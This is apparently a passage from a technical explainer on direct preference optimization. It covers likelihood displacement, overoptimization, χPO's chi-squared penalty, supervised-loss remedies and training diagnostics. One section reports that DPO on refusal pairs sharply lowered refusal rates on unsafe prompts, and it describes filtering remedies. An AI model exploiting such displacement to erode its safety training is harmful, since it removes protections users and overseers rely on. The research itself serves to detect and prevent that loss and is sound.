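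Yu and colleagues also tried applying their method only to tokens on which Huginn became confident early and then wavered. These made up 10.7 percent of the tokens and accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2 percentage points gained, but applying the contrast to every token still worked best.

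## How direct preference optimization drifts to unseen responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from an objective with a plausibility constraint, a KL penalty that keeps the trained policy near a reference policy. However, the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the training pairs. Training can therefore move probability to responses outside those pairs, and it often makes even the preferred responses less likely.

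### From a penalized reward to a loss on pairs

The original problem is to find the policy π that maximizes

(average reward r(y) over responses from π) − β·KL(π, π_ref)

To solve it, define a new distribution by tilting the reference toward high rewards:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z

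Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Every policy defines an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref). Z is impossible to compute in practice because it sums over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues eliminated it with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)). Both rewards contain the same β·log Z, so it cancels in the difference. Fitting the preference labels by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss from the first section, −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the log ratio for y₊ minus the log ratio for y₋.

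Each gradient step pushes log π(y₊) up and log π(y₋) down with equal weight. The weight is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half and shrinks as the gap Δ grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. But the weight shrinks slowly, halving only when Δ reaches about 1.1/β, which is 11 for β = 0.1 and 110 for β = 0.01. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) consider a single fixed β a weakness and adjust β for each pair.

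### Both responses can lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, not on their level. Suppose the reference gives y₊ and y₋ a probability of 0.2 each, all other responses share the remaining 0.6, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | π(y₊) | π(y₋) | All other responses | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
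| Both fall | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.49 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although the preferred response has lost nine tenths of its probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to optimize the objective, whatever happens to the preferred one. Lowering a probability also widens the gap with a smaller shift in probability than raising one does. Raising a response from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 0.09 of probability from others, while lowering one from 0.01 to 0.001 frees 0.009, yet each changes Δ by 2.3.

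If all the labels for a pair agree, no finite gap minimizes the DPO loss. Two related methods use losses that stop rewarding a wider gap once it reaches 1/β. With x = βΔ, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (x − 1)², which penalizes gaps beyond that point, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − x), which is flat there. Both losses still depend on Δ alone. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO therefore controls the ratio between the two responses but does not keep either one near the reference. At β = 0.1, log ratios of 5 and −5 give an IPO loss of zero, and so do −1 and −11.

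### Three responses and two contradictory labels

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate the problem with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. Nothing is known about y₃. The total loss is

−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

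which is lowest at Δ = 0. If the reference makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, every policy that also does so reaches this minimum. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore have the same loss. Strictly speaking, the second is a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a policy that gives y₁ and y₂ one in a million each qualifies.

The original KL penalty would differ between these policies. With a reference of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the first policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 and the second has one of 2.30.

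The same freedom exists in real datasets. Each comparison constrains one difference between two log ratios, and a dataset has perhaps a hundred thousand comparisons but vastly more possible responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues prove that the loss has infinitely many minimizers that put weight on responses outside the data if every prompt has such a response and the log probabilities of responses in the data can change without changing any compared difference. In the proof, they lower the probability of a response in the data without changing the loss, then give the freed probability to a response outside the data.

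Contradictory labels simplify the example by giving the DPO loss a finite minimum. Even without them, lowering both log probabilities in any pair by the same amount leaves Δ unchanged.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the penalty in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem that penalizes only the responses in the data. A response with density ratio r contributes π_ref·r·log r to the KL penalty, which is lowest at r = 1/e (about 0.37). The ratios of all possible responses cannot fall to 0.37 together, because the probabilities must add up to one, but the ratios of all responses in the data can if the lost probability goes to responses that carry no penalty. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimal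 policies for this second problem give every response in the data at most 37 percent of its reference probability.

These results describe what the loss permits. A neural network cannot change each response's probability independently, so its architecture and training determine which minimizer it approaches. This can help or hurt, and Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which a restricted set of policies makes DPO extrapolate wrongly to responses outside the data and lower the probability of preferred responses. The drift is also not a search for better answers, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that the objective contains no explicit gradient toward high-reward responses missing from the comparisons.

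### Overoptimization within a single epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the consequences on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

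For all three methods, the win rate first rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference increased, then fell. The kind of curve that describes overoptimization of separate reward models fitted these results well.

At wide KL budgets (small values of β), the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked in quality about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, or pass through the data. With 92,000 pairs and batches of 128, that is about 180 updates, so quality began to fall soon after the learning rate reached its full value at update 150. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorization of repeated examples is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

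IPO was more resistant to overoptimization. It generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC for the same β, and the largest model showed little or none with it. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from its reference than the larger models did, produced worse summaries and overoptimized almost immediately. The researchers lacked the resources to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues beyond that size. They saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data.

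DPO is known to make outputs longer, but length alone did not explain the decline. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization. Length predicted the implicit reward much better in the smallest model than in the larger ones, which suggests that weak models rely more on simple features.

To see where the probability goes, the researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a decision tree with three choices at each step, where they could compute the probability of every path. After supervised training on three paths, they gave the network a single preference between two of them. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them. The amounts varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as expected if the loss has many minimizers.

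### Some decline is normal

The likelihood of preferred responses can fall even when nothing has gone wrong in training. The reference has often already had supervised training on those responses, so they resemble its samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference is −KL(π_ref, π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference.

In the Australian example, the average log ratio over the small model's outputs is likewise negative, even though the large model is much more likely to name the right capital. The argument holds only approximately for preference data, because preferred responses are better than average samples.

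Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted the win rate against this decline on held-out data. As the decline grew, the win rate rose at first, then fell past a certain point.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The best results came at intermediate likelihoods, and neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved quality. Slightly lower likelihoods went with more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts, while higher likelihoods went with better scores on factual questions, so how far the likelihood should fall depends on the task.

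### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

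To rule out complicated causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs, and some of the tokens that gained probability.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
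|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the model's response still agrees with the statement. The smaller fall from 0.65 to 0.44 is worse because some of the probability goes to the opposite answer. The size of the decline is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Displacement also occurred with IPO, so IPO's advantage on summaries does not mean it prevents displacement.

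Razin and colleagues attribute the opposite answers to how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector h, and each token's raw score is the dot product of h with that token's vector. A training step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

In an invented example, each vector has two coordinates, and the first stands for negation. The token vectors are "No" = (2, 1), "Never" = (2, −1) and "Yes" = (−2, 2), which stay fixed for simplicity, and h starts at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so training on this pair raises only the second coordinate of h, where "Yes" has the largest value.

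| h | No | Never | Yes | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 87% | 2% | 12% | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 50% | 0.02% | 50% | 6 |
| (1, 6) | 12% | under 0.001% | 88% | 10 |

The gap keeps widening and the loss keeps falling, but "Yes" becomes the most probable response. Stopping early would have left "No" slightly more probable than at the start.

Drift can also arise in longer responses because, once two responses have diverged, training only lowers the probability of the rejected one's later tokens. Each such update raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gains ninety times as much as one with 0.01. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to these downward updates. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025)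 proves that probability can flow to non-preferred outputs, particularly those that were already likely.

Unlike "Net-Message" in contrastive decoding, a response that is missing from DPO's preference pairs may still be common under the reference model. If it is, a probability floor would not remove it.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

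| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. Pairs of two refusals resemble "No over Never", because training makes one refusal less likely and also suppresses much of what refusals have in common. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals caused a similar drop.

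### Filtering out similar pairs

The proposed remedy is to drop pairs whose responses look too similar to the model. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H₊·H₋ − H₊·H₊

and a higher value means more similar responses. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-rated responses, the ranking by CHES exactly matched the ranking by how far the preferred responses' likelihood fell. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict the decline, and neither did the similarity of their final hidden vectors.

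In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate above its starting value. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less.

Discarding at least 85 percent of the data is a serious drawback, and the filter seems to be a poor choice for general chat. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, tested it by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measuring the length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Plain DPO scored 9.4 percent. Filtering by CHES scored 8.1 percent when it kept 90 percent of the pairs and 6.2 percent when it kept half. Computing the CHES scores took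 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes for training on the full dataset.

This does not contradict the refusal result. Razin and colleagues expected displacement to be mostly benign in general instruction following, and Pang and colleagues kept far more pairs than the filter retained in the safety experiment. They also found that DPO does worse on pairs with close quality ratings, though those pairs still helped when the model simply imitated the preferred response. In their data, responses with close ratings tended to be less similar in text by one measure, so close ratings do not imply similar texts.

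### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms that the decline is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses also fall sharply on test data.

Pipano and colleagues tracked the decline over four epochs of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with β = 0.01. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept losing it in every later epoch. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's in 51.8 percent of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four, so the extra training left the model clearly worse than before DPO.

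The main disagreement is whether the decline needs fixing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) largely suppresses it with a supervised term, but repeats the point that displacement is not necessarily harmful. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple testing. That is a reason to check a training run for harm before adopting a more complicated loss.

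### What to log during training

The DPO loss can improve while the policy drifts, so it is a poor guide to quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the loss and the win rate among models of the same size. The accuracy of the implicit reward, which is how often it ranks the preferred response higher, can also improve during drift and predicted the win rate no better.

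The most basic addition is to record the log ratios of preferred and rejected responses separately, on held-out pairs. If both fall, probability is moving to other responses. Pipano and colleagues plot histograms of the preferred responses' log ratios, which reveal extreme declines that an average can hide. Log ratios are naturally larger for longer responses, so dividing by the number of tokens makes them easier to compare.

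These records still cover only responses in the data. To measure drift on other responses, one can sample from the policy and average the samples' log ratios, which estimates the KL divergence from the reference. In the three-response example, only such samples would show that y₃ had gained most of the probability. A human or model can also judge the same samples. Since quality can peak in the first quarter of an epoch, the first checkpoints should come well before the epoch ends.

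Shi and colleagues propose two signals that require no judge, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first, as the probabilities of alternatives rose toward those of the preferred tokens. It later began to fall, often at about the same time as the win rate, because other tokens had begun to dominate. The second signal is the ten tokens' total probability. With a hinge loss similar to SLiC, entropy kept rising, but this total fell and the output became more random.

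Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they give no value that suits every model. Some prompts, such as a request for a random number, also call for a broad distribution. Tracking changes in entropy on a fixed set of prompts is safer than comparing absolute values between tasks.

None of these numbers can distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement. In the refusal experiment, only a direct count of refusals would have revealed the problem. For short answers, listing the tokens that gained the most probability since the start of training is enough. For longer ones, someone has to classify sampled responses by the behavior training was meant to change, preferably including prompts for which both responses in the preference pair were of the same kind.

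## Choosing the penalty in preference training

The KL penalty behind direct preference optimization (DPO) only weakly discourages moving probability to responses that the reference model almost never produces. Adding a chi-squared penalty discourages this very strongly and takes only a one-line change to the DPO loss. The theory clearly supports this change, but the few experiments so far have had mixed results. Other remedies keep the KL penalty and add a supervised loss on good responses, or combine several separately trained models.

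### The price of a rare response

Take again a policy that copies the reference but gives 1 percent of its probability to a rare response, this time one with a reference probability of one in a billion. The density ratio for that response is 10 million. The KL divergence is

0.01·log(10⁷) + 0.99·log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

and the average density ratio over the policy's outputs is

0.01·10⁷ + 0.99·0.99 ≈ 100,000

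If the response were ten times rarer under the reference, the KL divergence would rise by only 0.02 nats, but the average ratio would rise tenfold.

An optimizer makes this move if the gain in estimated reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose training has overrated the rare response by 1 relative to all others, and β is 0.05. Moving 1 percent of the probability to that response adds 0.01 to the average estimated reward. The KL penalty is 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.008, so the optimizer makes the move. With half the chi-squared divergence in place of KL, the penalty would be about 2,500. The next table shows the result of optimizing with each penalty.

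| Penalty, β = 0.05 | Final probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|
| KL | 33% |
| KL in the opposite order | 95% |
| KL plus half of chi-squared | 0.000002% |

The opposite order, usually called forward KL, averages log(π_ref/π) over outputs from the reference. It penalizes a policy for dropping the reference's usual responses but hardly at all for adding new ones, so it gives the least protection here.

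Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared divergence because it limits how much reward errors can grow when a policy moves away from the reference. The policy's average error equals the reference's average of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average ratio over the policy's outputs) × (root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs)

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, a policy with an average ratio of 2 has an average error of at most 0.14. For the policy with an average ratio of 100,000, the limit is 32, which is useless if rewards range from 0 to 1.

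### Deriving χPO

The method of Huang and colleagues is called χPO, for chi-squared preference optimization. Let z be the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The derivation starts from the same problem as DPO, but the penalty is β times a mixed divergence:

½·χ²(π, π_ref) + KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref·[½(z − 1)² + z·log z]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. The reward minus β times the derivative of the bracket must therefore be the same for every response. That derivative is (z − 1) + (log z + 1), or z + log z, which gives

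r(y) = β·(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt

As in DPO, the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss becomes

−log σ( β[z₊ + log z₊] − β[z₋ + log z₋] )

where z₊ and z₋ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO has log z in place of z + log z, which is called the link function. χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range, ±2R if true rewards run from 0 to R.

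The KL part has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to zero. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference. With a pure penalty of half the chi-squared divergence, the probability of the worse one drops to zero once the reward gap reaches 2β, which is 0.1 for β = 0.05. Gaps of 0.1 and 1 then produce the same policy, so the rewards can't be recovered from the policy, and DPO's derivation requires recovering them. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as z approaches zero. Its weight hardly matters in theory, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ·log z with any 0 < γ ≤ 1.

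### A cap on the density ratio

The new link function limits how far the optimal policy can raise any response's probability relative to the reference. The ratio z averages 1 over the reference's outputs, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and its link value is at most 1. If rewards range from 0 to R, no other response's link value can be more than R/β higher. The largest ratio therefore satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, and since log z is positive when z is above 1, z is at most 1 + R/β. For the KL penalty, the same argument gives a bound of exp(R/β).

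| β, with R = 1 | Largest ratio with χPO | Largest ratio with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.005 | 201 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

A reward range of 1 is a modest assumption, because in the Bradley-Terry model it means people prefer the best response to the worst only 73 percent of the time. If they prefer it 99 percent of the time, R is 4.6, and at β = 0.05 the limits become 93 and about 10⁴⁰.

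The mixed penalty is a divergence penalty that in effect caps the ratio, but only from above. With either penalty, a response's probability can still fall to roughly exp(−R/β) of its reference value, which is about two billionths for R = 1 and β = 0.05.

The cap also applies to the exact solution of the penalized problem, which training may not reach. Like DPO's, χPO's loss contains only the responses in the training pairs. In the earlier example with three responses and two contradictory labels, the loss is just as low for a policy that gives almost all its probability to the third response. A ratio cap does not exclude that policy either, because the third response has a reference probability of 0.10, so its ratio cannot exceed 10. More pairs from the reference would help, since they would soon include the third response.

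The cap is very strict for long responses. On a 200-token response, a cap of 21 lets each token's probability rise by an average of only 1.5 percent. If training raises each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio for the whole response is about 7 × 10¹⁵. Such a change may be harmless, but the pure form of χPO would treat it as an enormous departure. Large ratios can also destabilize training, because the link function's slope with respect to log z is 1 + z. A rejected response with a ratio of 1,000 affects the gradient about a thousand times as much as it would in DPO for the same gap between implicit rewards.

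### When the data cannot decide

Huang and colleagues compare the penalties in an example with one prompt and four responses. The version below assumes 1,000 comparisons.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrongly fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of these two reward functions is correct, but not which one. With a probability of about 13.5 percent, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so the two functions fit the data equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one. The learner then can't identify the rare good response from the data, but a careful method should still do about as well as always giving the standard response, which earns 0.5.

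DPO and χPO start from the same wrong reward function here but turn it into different policies:

| β | DPO: standard | DPO: rare and bad | DPO: true reward | χPO: standard | χPO: rare and bad | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 12.8% | 0.43 | 95.7% | 0.3% | 0.48 |
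| 0.2 | 91.4% | 1.1% | 0.46 | 79.1% | 0.2% | 0.40 |

At β = 0.05, DPO scores far below the reference's 0.25. It also lowers the probability of the standard response from 50 to 4 percent, although that response wins most of its comparisons with the common bad one.

A larger β protects DPO from one bad response but leaves more probability on another, more common one. No β raises DPO's true reward above about 0.47. With the best β, DPO's shortfall in true reward still shrinks like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, the same rate that the theory guarantees for χPO. DPO does much worse when Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example. Its shortfall then shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's still shrinks like 1/√n.

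At β = 0.2, however, χPO does worse than DPO. The same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, so comparing the methods at a single β can favor either one.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy that one might have wanted. Let C be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, which is its average density ratio. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from the reference, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Up to constant factors, χPO's shortfall in true reward is at most

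√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from holding the policy too close to the reference, and the third is the loss from overoptimization. The best β is ε/√C. This limit requires good coverage of only the comparison policy, while the corresponding limit for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if nobody would want that policy.

In the four-response example, always giving the standard response has C = 2, so the theorem guarantees a result close to that policy with a moderate amount of data. It guarantees almost nothing for the policy of always giving the rare good response, which has C = 2,000.

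The theorem assumes that the responses in the training pairs come from the reference and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes realizability, which means that the model can represent the exact optimum of the mixed penalty. Finally, it requires that, for every policy the model could become, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most some limit V. One can measure this difference on samples but not on every pair of possible responses, and the clip in the loss acts only on the training pairs.

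There is also no known way to choose the best β from the data, because C depends on a policy that nobody has yet found. If β depends only on the amount of data, the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C, which is a hundred times as many when C = 100.

The constants in the error limit are too large to use for planning a dataset. The limit contains a factor of e^(2R), because when one response almost always wins, comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor, e^(4R), which is about 500 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which can be cyclic (people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A).

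A KL penalty may still be adequate when combined with pessimistic reward estimates, which subtract an allowance for uncertainty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that this combination nearly achieves a guarantee based on one policy's coverage, although the guarantee is for the reward minus the penalty, not the reward alone. DPO makes no allowance for uncertainty. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known analyses that achieve similarly fast learning rates without such an allowance either require data that cover every candidate policy or contain a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

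### The test on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR dataset with a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors over three training runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
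| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. At β = 0.005, DPO fails completely while χPO remains usable. χPO therefore helps mainly by tolerating a weak penalty or long training, and its best performance is not evidently higher than DPO's. It can still overoptimize, since its win rate at β = 0.05 falls from 56.5 to 48.0 percent after four epochs.

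This is a small test, with one small model, one task, one judge, two values of β and 512 test prompts. Prompt sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison also somewhat favored χPO, because at each β the researchers tuned two extra parameters that DPO lacks.

The researchers found that density ratios could make training unstable, so they clipped the log ratio and also tried replacing z with its fourth root. These changes alter the method considerably. The published settings suggest only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used the plain link function z + log z. With the fourth root, the ratio cap becomes (1 + R/β)⁴, which is about 190,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.05. This is far below the KL limit of 5 × 10⁸ but far above the plain link function's limit of 21. Huang and colleagues say the weaker penalty has a similar guarantee, but one that improves more slowly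 as data are added.

The analysis also covers a version with a separate reward model. This version uses reinforcement learning to maximize the estimated reward minus β times a smoothed density ratio, π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. The smoothing removes the need for the limit V on implicit rewards. The TL;DR experiments did not include this version.

### Adding a supervised loss

Several groups, led by Liu, Cen and Fisch, proposed in 2024 to keep DPO's loss and add a supervised term that rewards the model for giving good responses a high probability. A common form is

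−log σ(βΔ) − λ·log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)]

where Δ is again the gap between the two log ratios. The new term makes it costly to lower the preferred response. In the earlier table of three policies, DPO's loss was 0.63 for the intended change and 0.49 when both responses lost probability. With λ = 0.1, these losses become 0.56 and 0.72, so the intended change is now better.

If the weight λ is too large, the supervised term can easily overwhelm the preference loss. At the start of training, the gradient on log π(y₊) has a weight of β/2 from DPO's loss and λ from the supervised term. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) tests a baseline of this type with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, which makes the supervised weight 20 times as large. Such a method is closer to supervised training with a small preference correction than to DPO.

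The theoretical case rests on pessimism. Liu and colleagues started with the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function consistent with the data. This policy has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage but is hard to find for a language model, so they reversed the order, choosing the least favorable reward function first and then the best policy for it. The problem then becomes DPO plus a supervised term on responses from a baseline distribution, such as the reference policy or the preferred responses in the data.

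The two orders are equivalent if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size do not satisfy this condition in general.

Huang and colleagues use the four-response example, in which the reference gives the rare good and the rare bad response the same probability. The policies for the two reward functions therefore have the same average log probability on samples from the reference. This makes the supervised term the same for both policies, so it cannot favor either one, however large its weight. With a second prompt added, the failure occurs for every β. For a small β, the shortfall in reward is at least 1/16 with a probability of at least 6 percent, and more data does not improve this.

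Allowing averages of reward functions would fix the problem in this example. The average of the two functions gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the same as the standard response. With this average as the reward function, 1,000 comparisons, and β = 0.05, DPO would choose the standard response 99.8 percent of the time.

The counterexample shows that the guarantee does not extend to neural networks, but not that the supervised term usually fails. A large network could probably represent the average in such a simple case. The term also prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, which is stronger practical evidence than a constructed counterexample.

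### Independent tests and later variants

The guarantees for χPO and for the supervised term depend on knowing, at least approximately, where the training responses came from. Many projects use UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO for cases like this. PEPO splits the preference data into two or more parts and trains a separate lightweight DPO-style model on each. When generating text, it gives each candidate the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales. A response that only one model overrates therefore stays improbable.

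Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared the models' answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. Each method's win rate is from its best epoch.

| Model | χPO | DPO with supervised loss | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.7% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 82.8% | 72.4% | 87.2% |

χPO was clearly better than the supervised loss on Mistral and about equal on Llama. PEPO won both times, but its own designers ran the test, and choosing the best epoch hides how fast each method declines afterwards. They report that plain DPO improved in the first few epochs and then fell, while PEPO leveled off once it had enough models. Too many models hurt, because each had less training data. The method also has to run several models to generate text and does not produce a single set of weights for further training.

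*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties on dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the preferred responses in the data.

| Method | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| DPO with forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| χPO | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| Ratio matching, best version | 57.0% | 3.01 |

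χPO raised the win rate by 5 points but made the outputs less varied. On TL;DR summaries with the larger model GPT-J, it was slightly worse than DPO, with 46.0 against 47.0 percent, and again less varied. All methods used the same β, so the result does not show which would be best after tuning. It does show that replacing the penalty without retuning may bring no benefit.

Kim and colleagues' method, ratio matching, keeps DPO's KL penalty and optimal policy but changes how strongly each pair affects training. Unlike DPO, some versions put more weight on pairs with a wide gap between the two responses. On TL;DR, the best version beat the preferred summaries 61.0 percent of the time. But changing the weights does not add a plausibility constraint, since the KL penalty's limit of exp(R/β) still applies. Good results at one β are therefore little evidence of how the method would perform with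 a weaker penalty or longer training.

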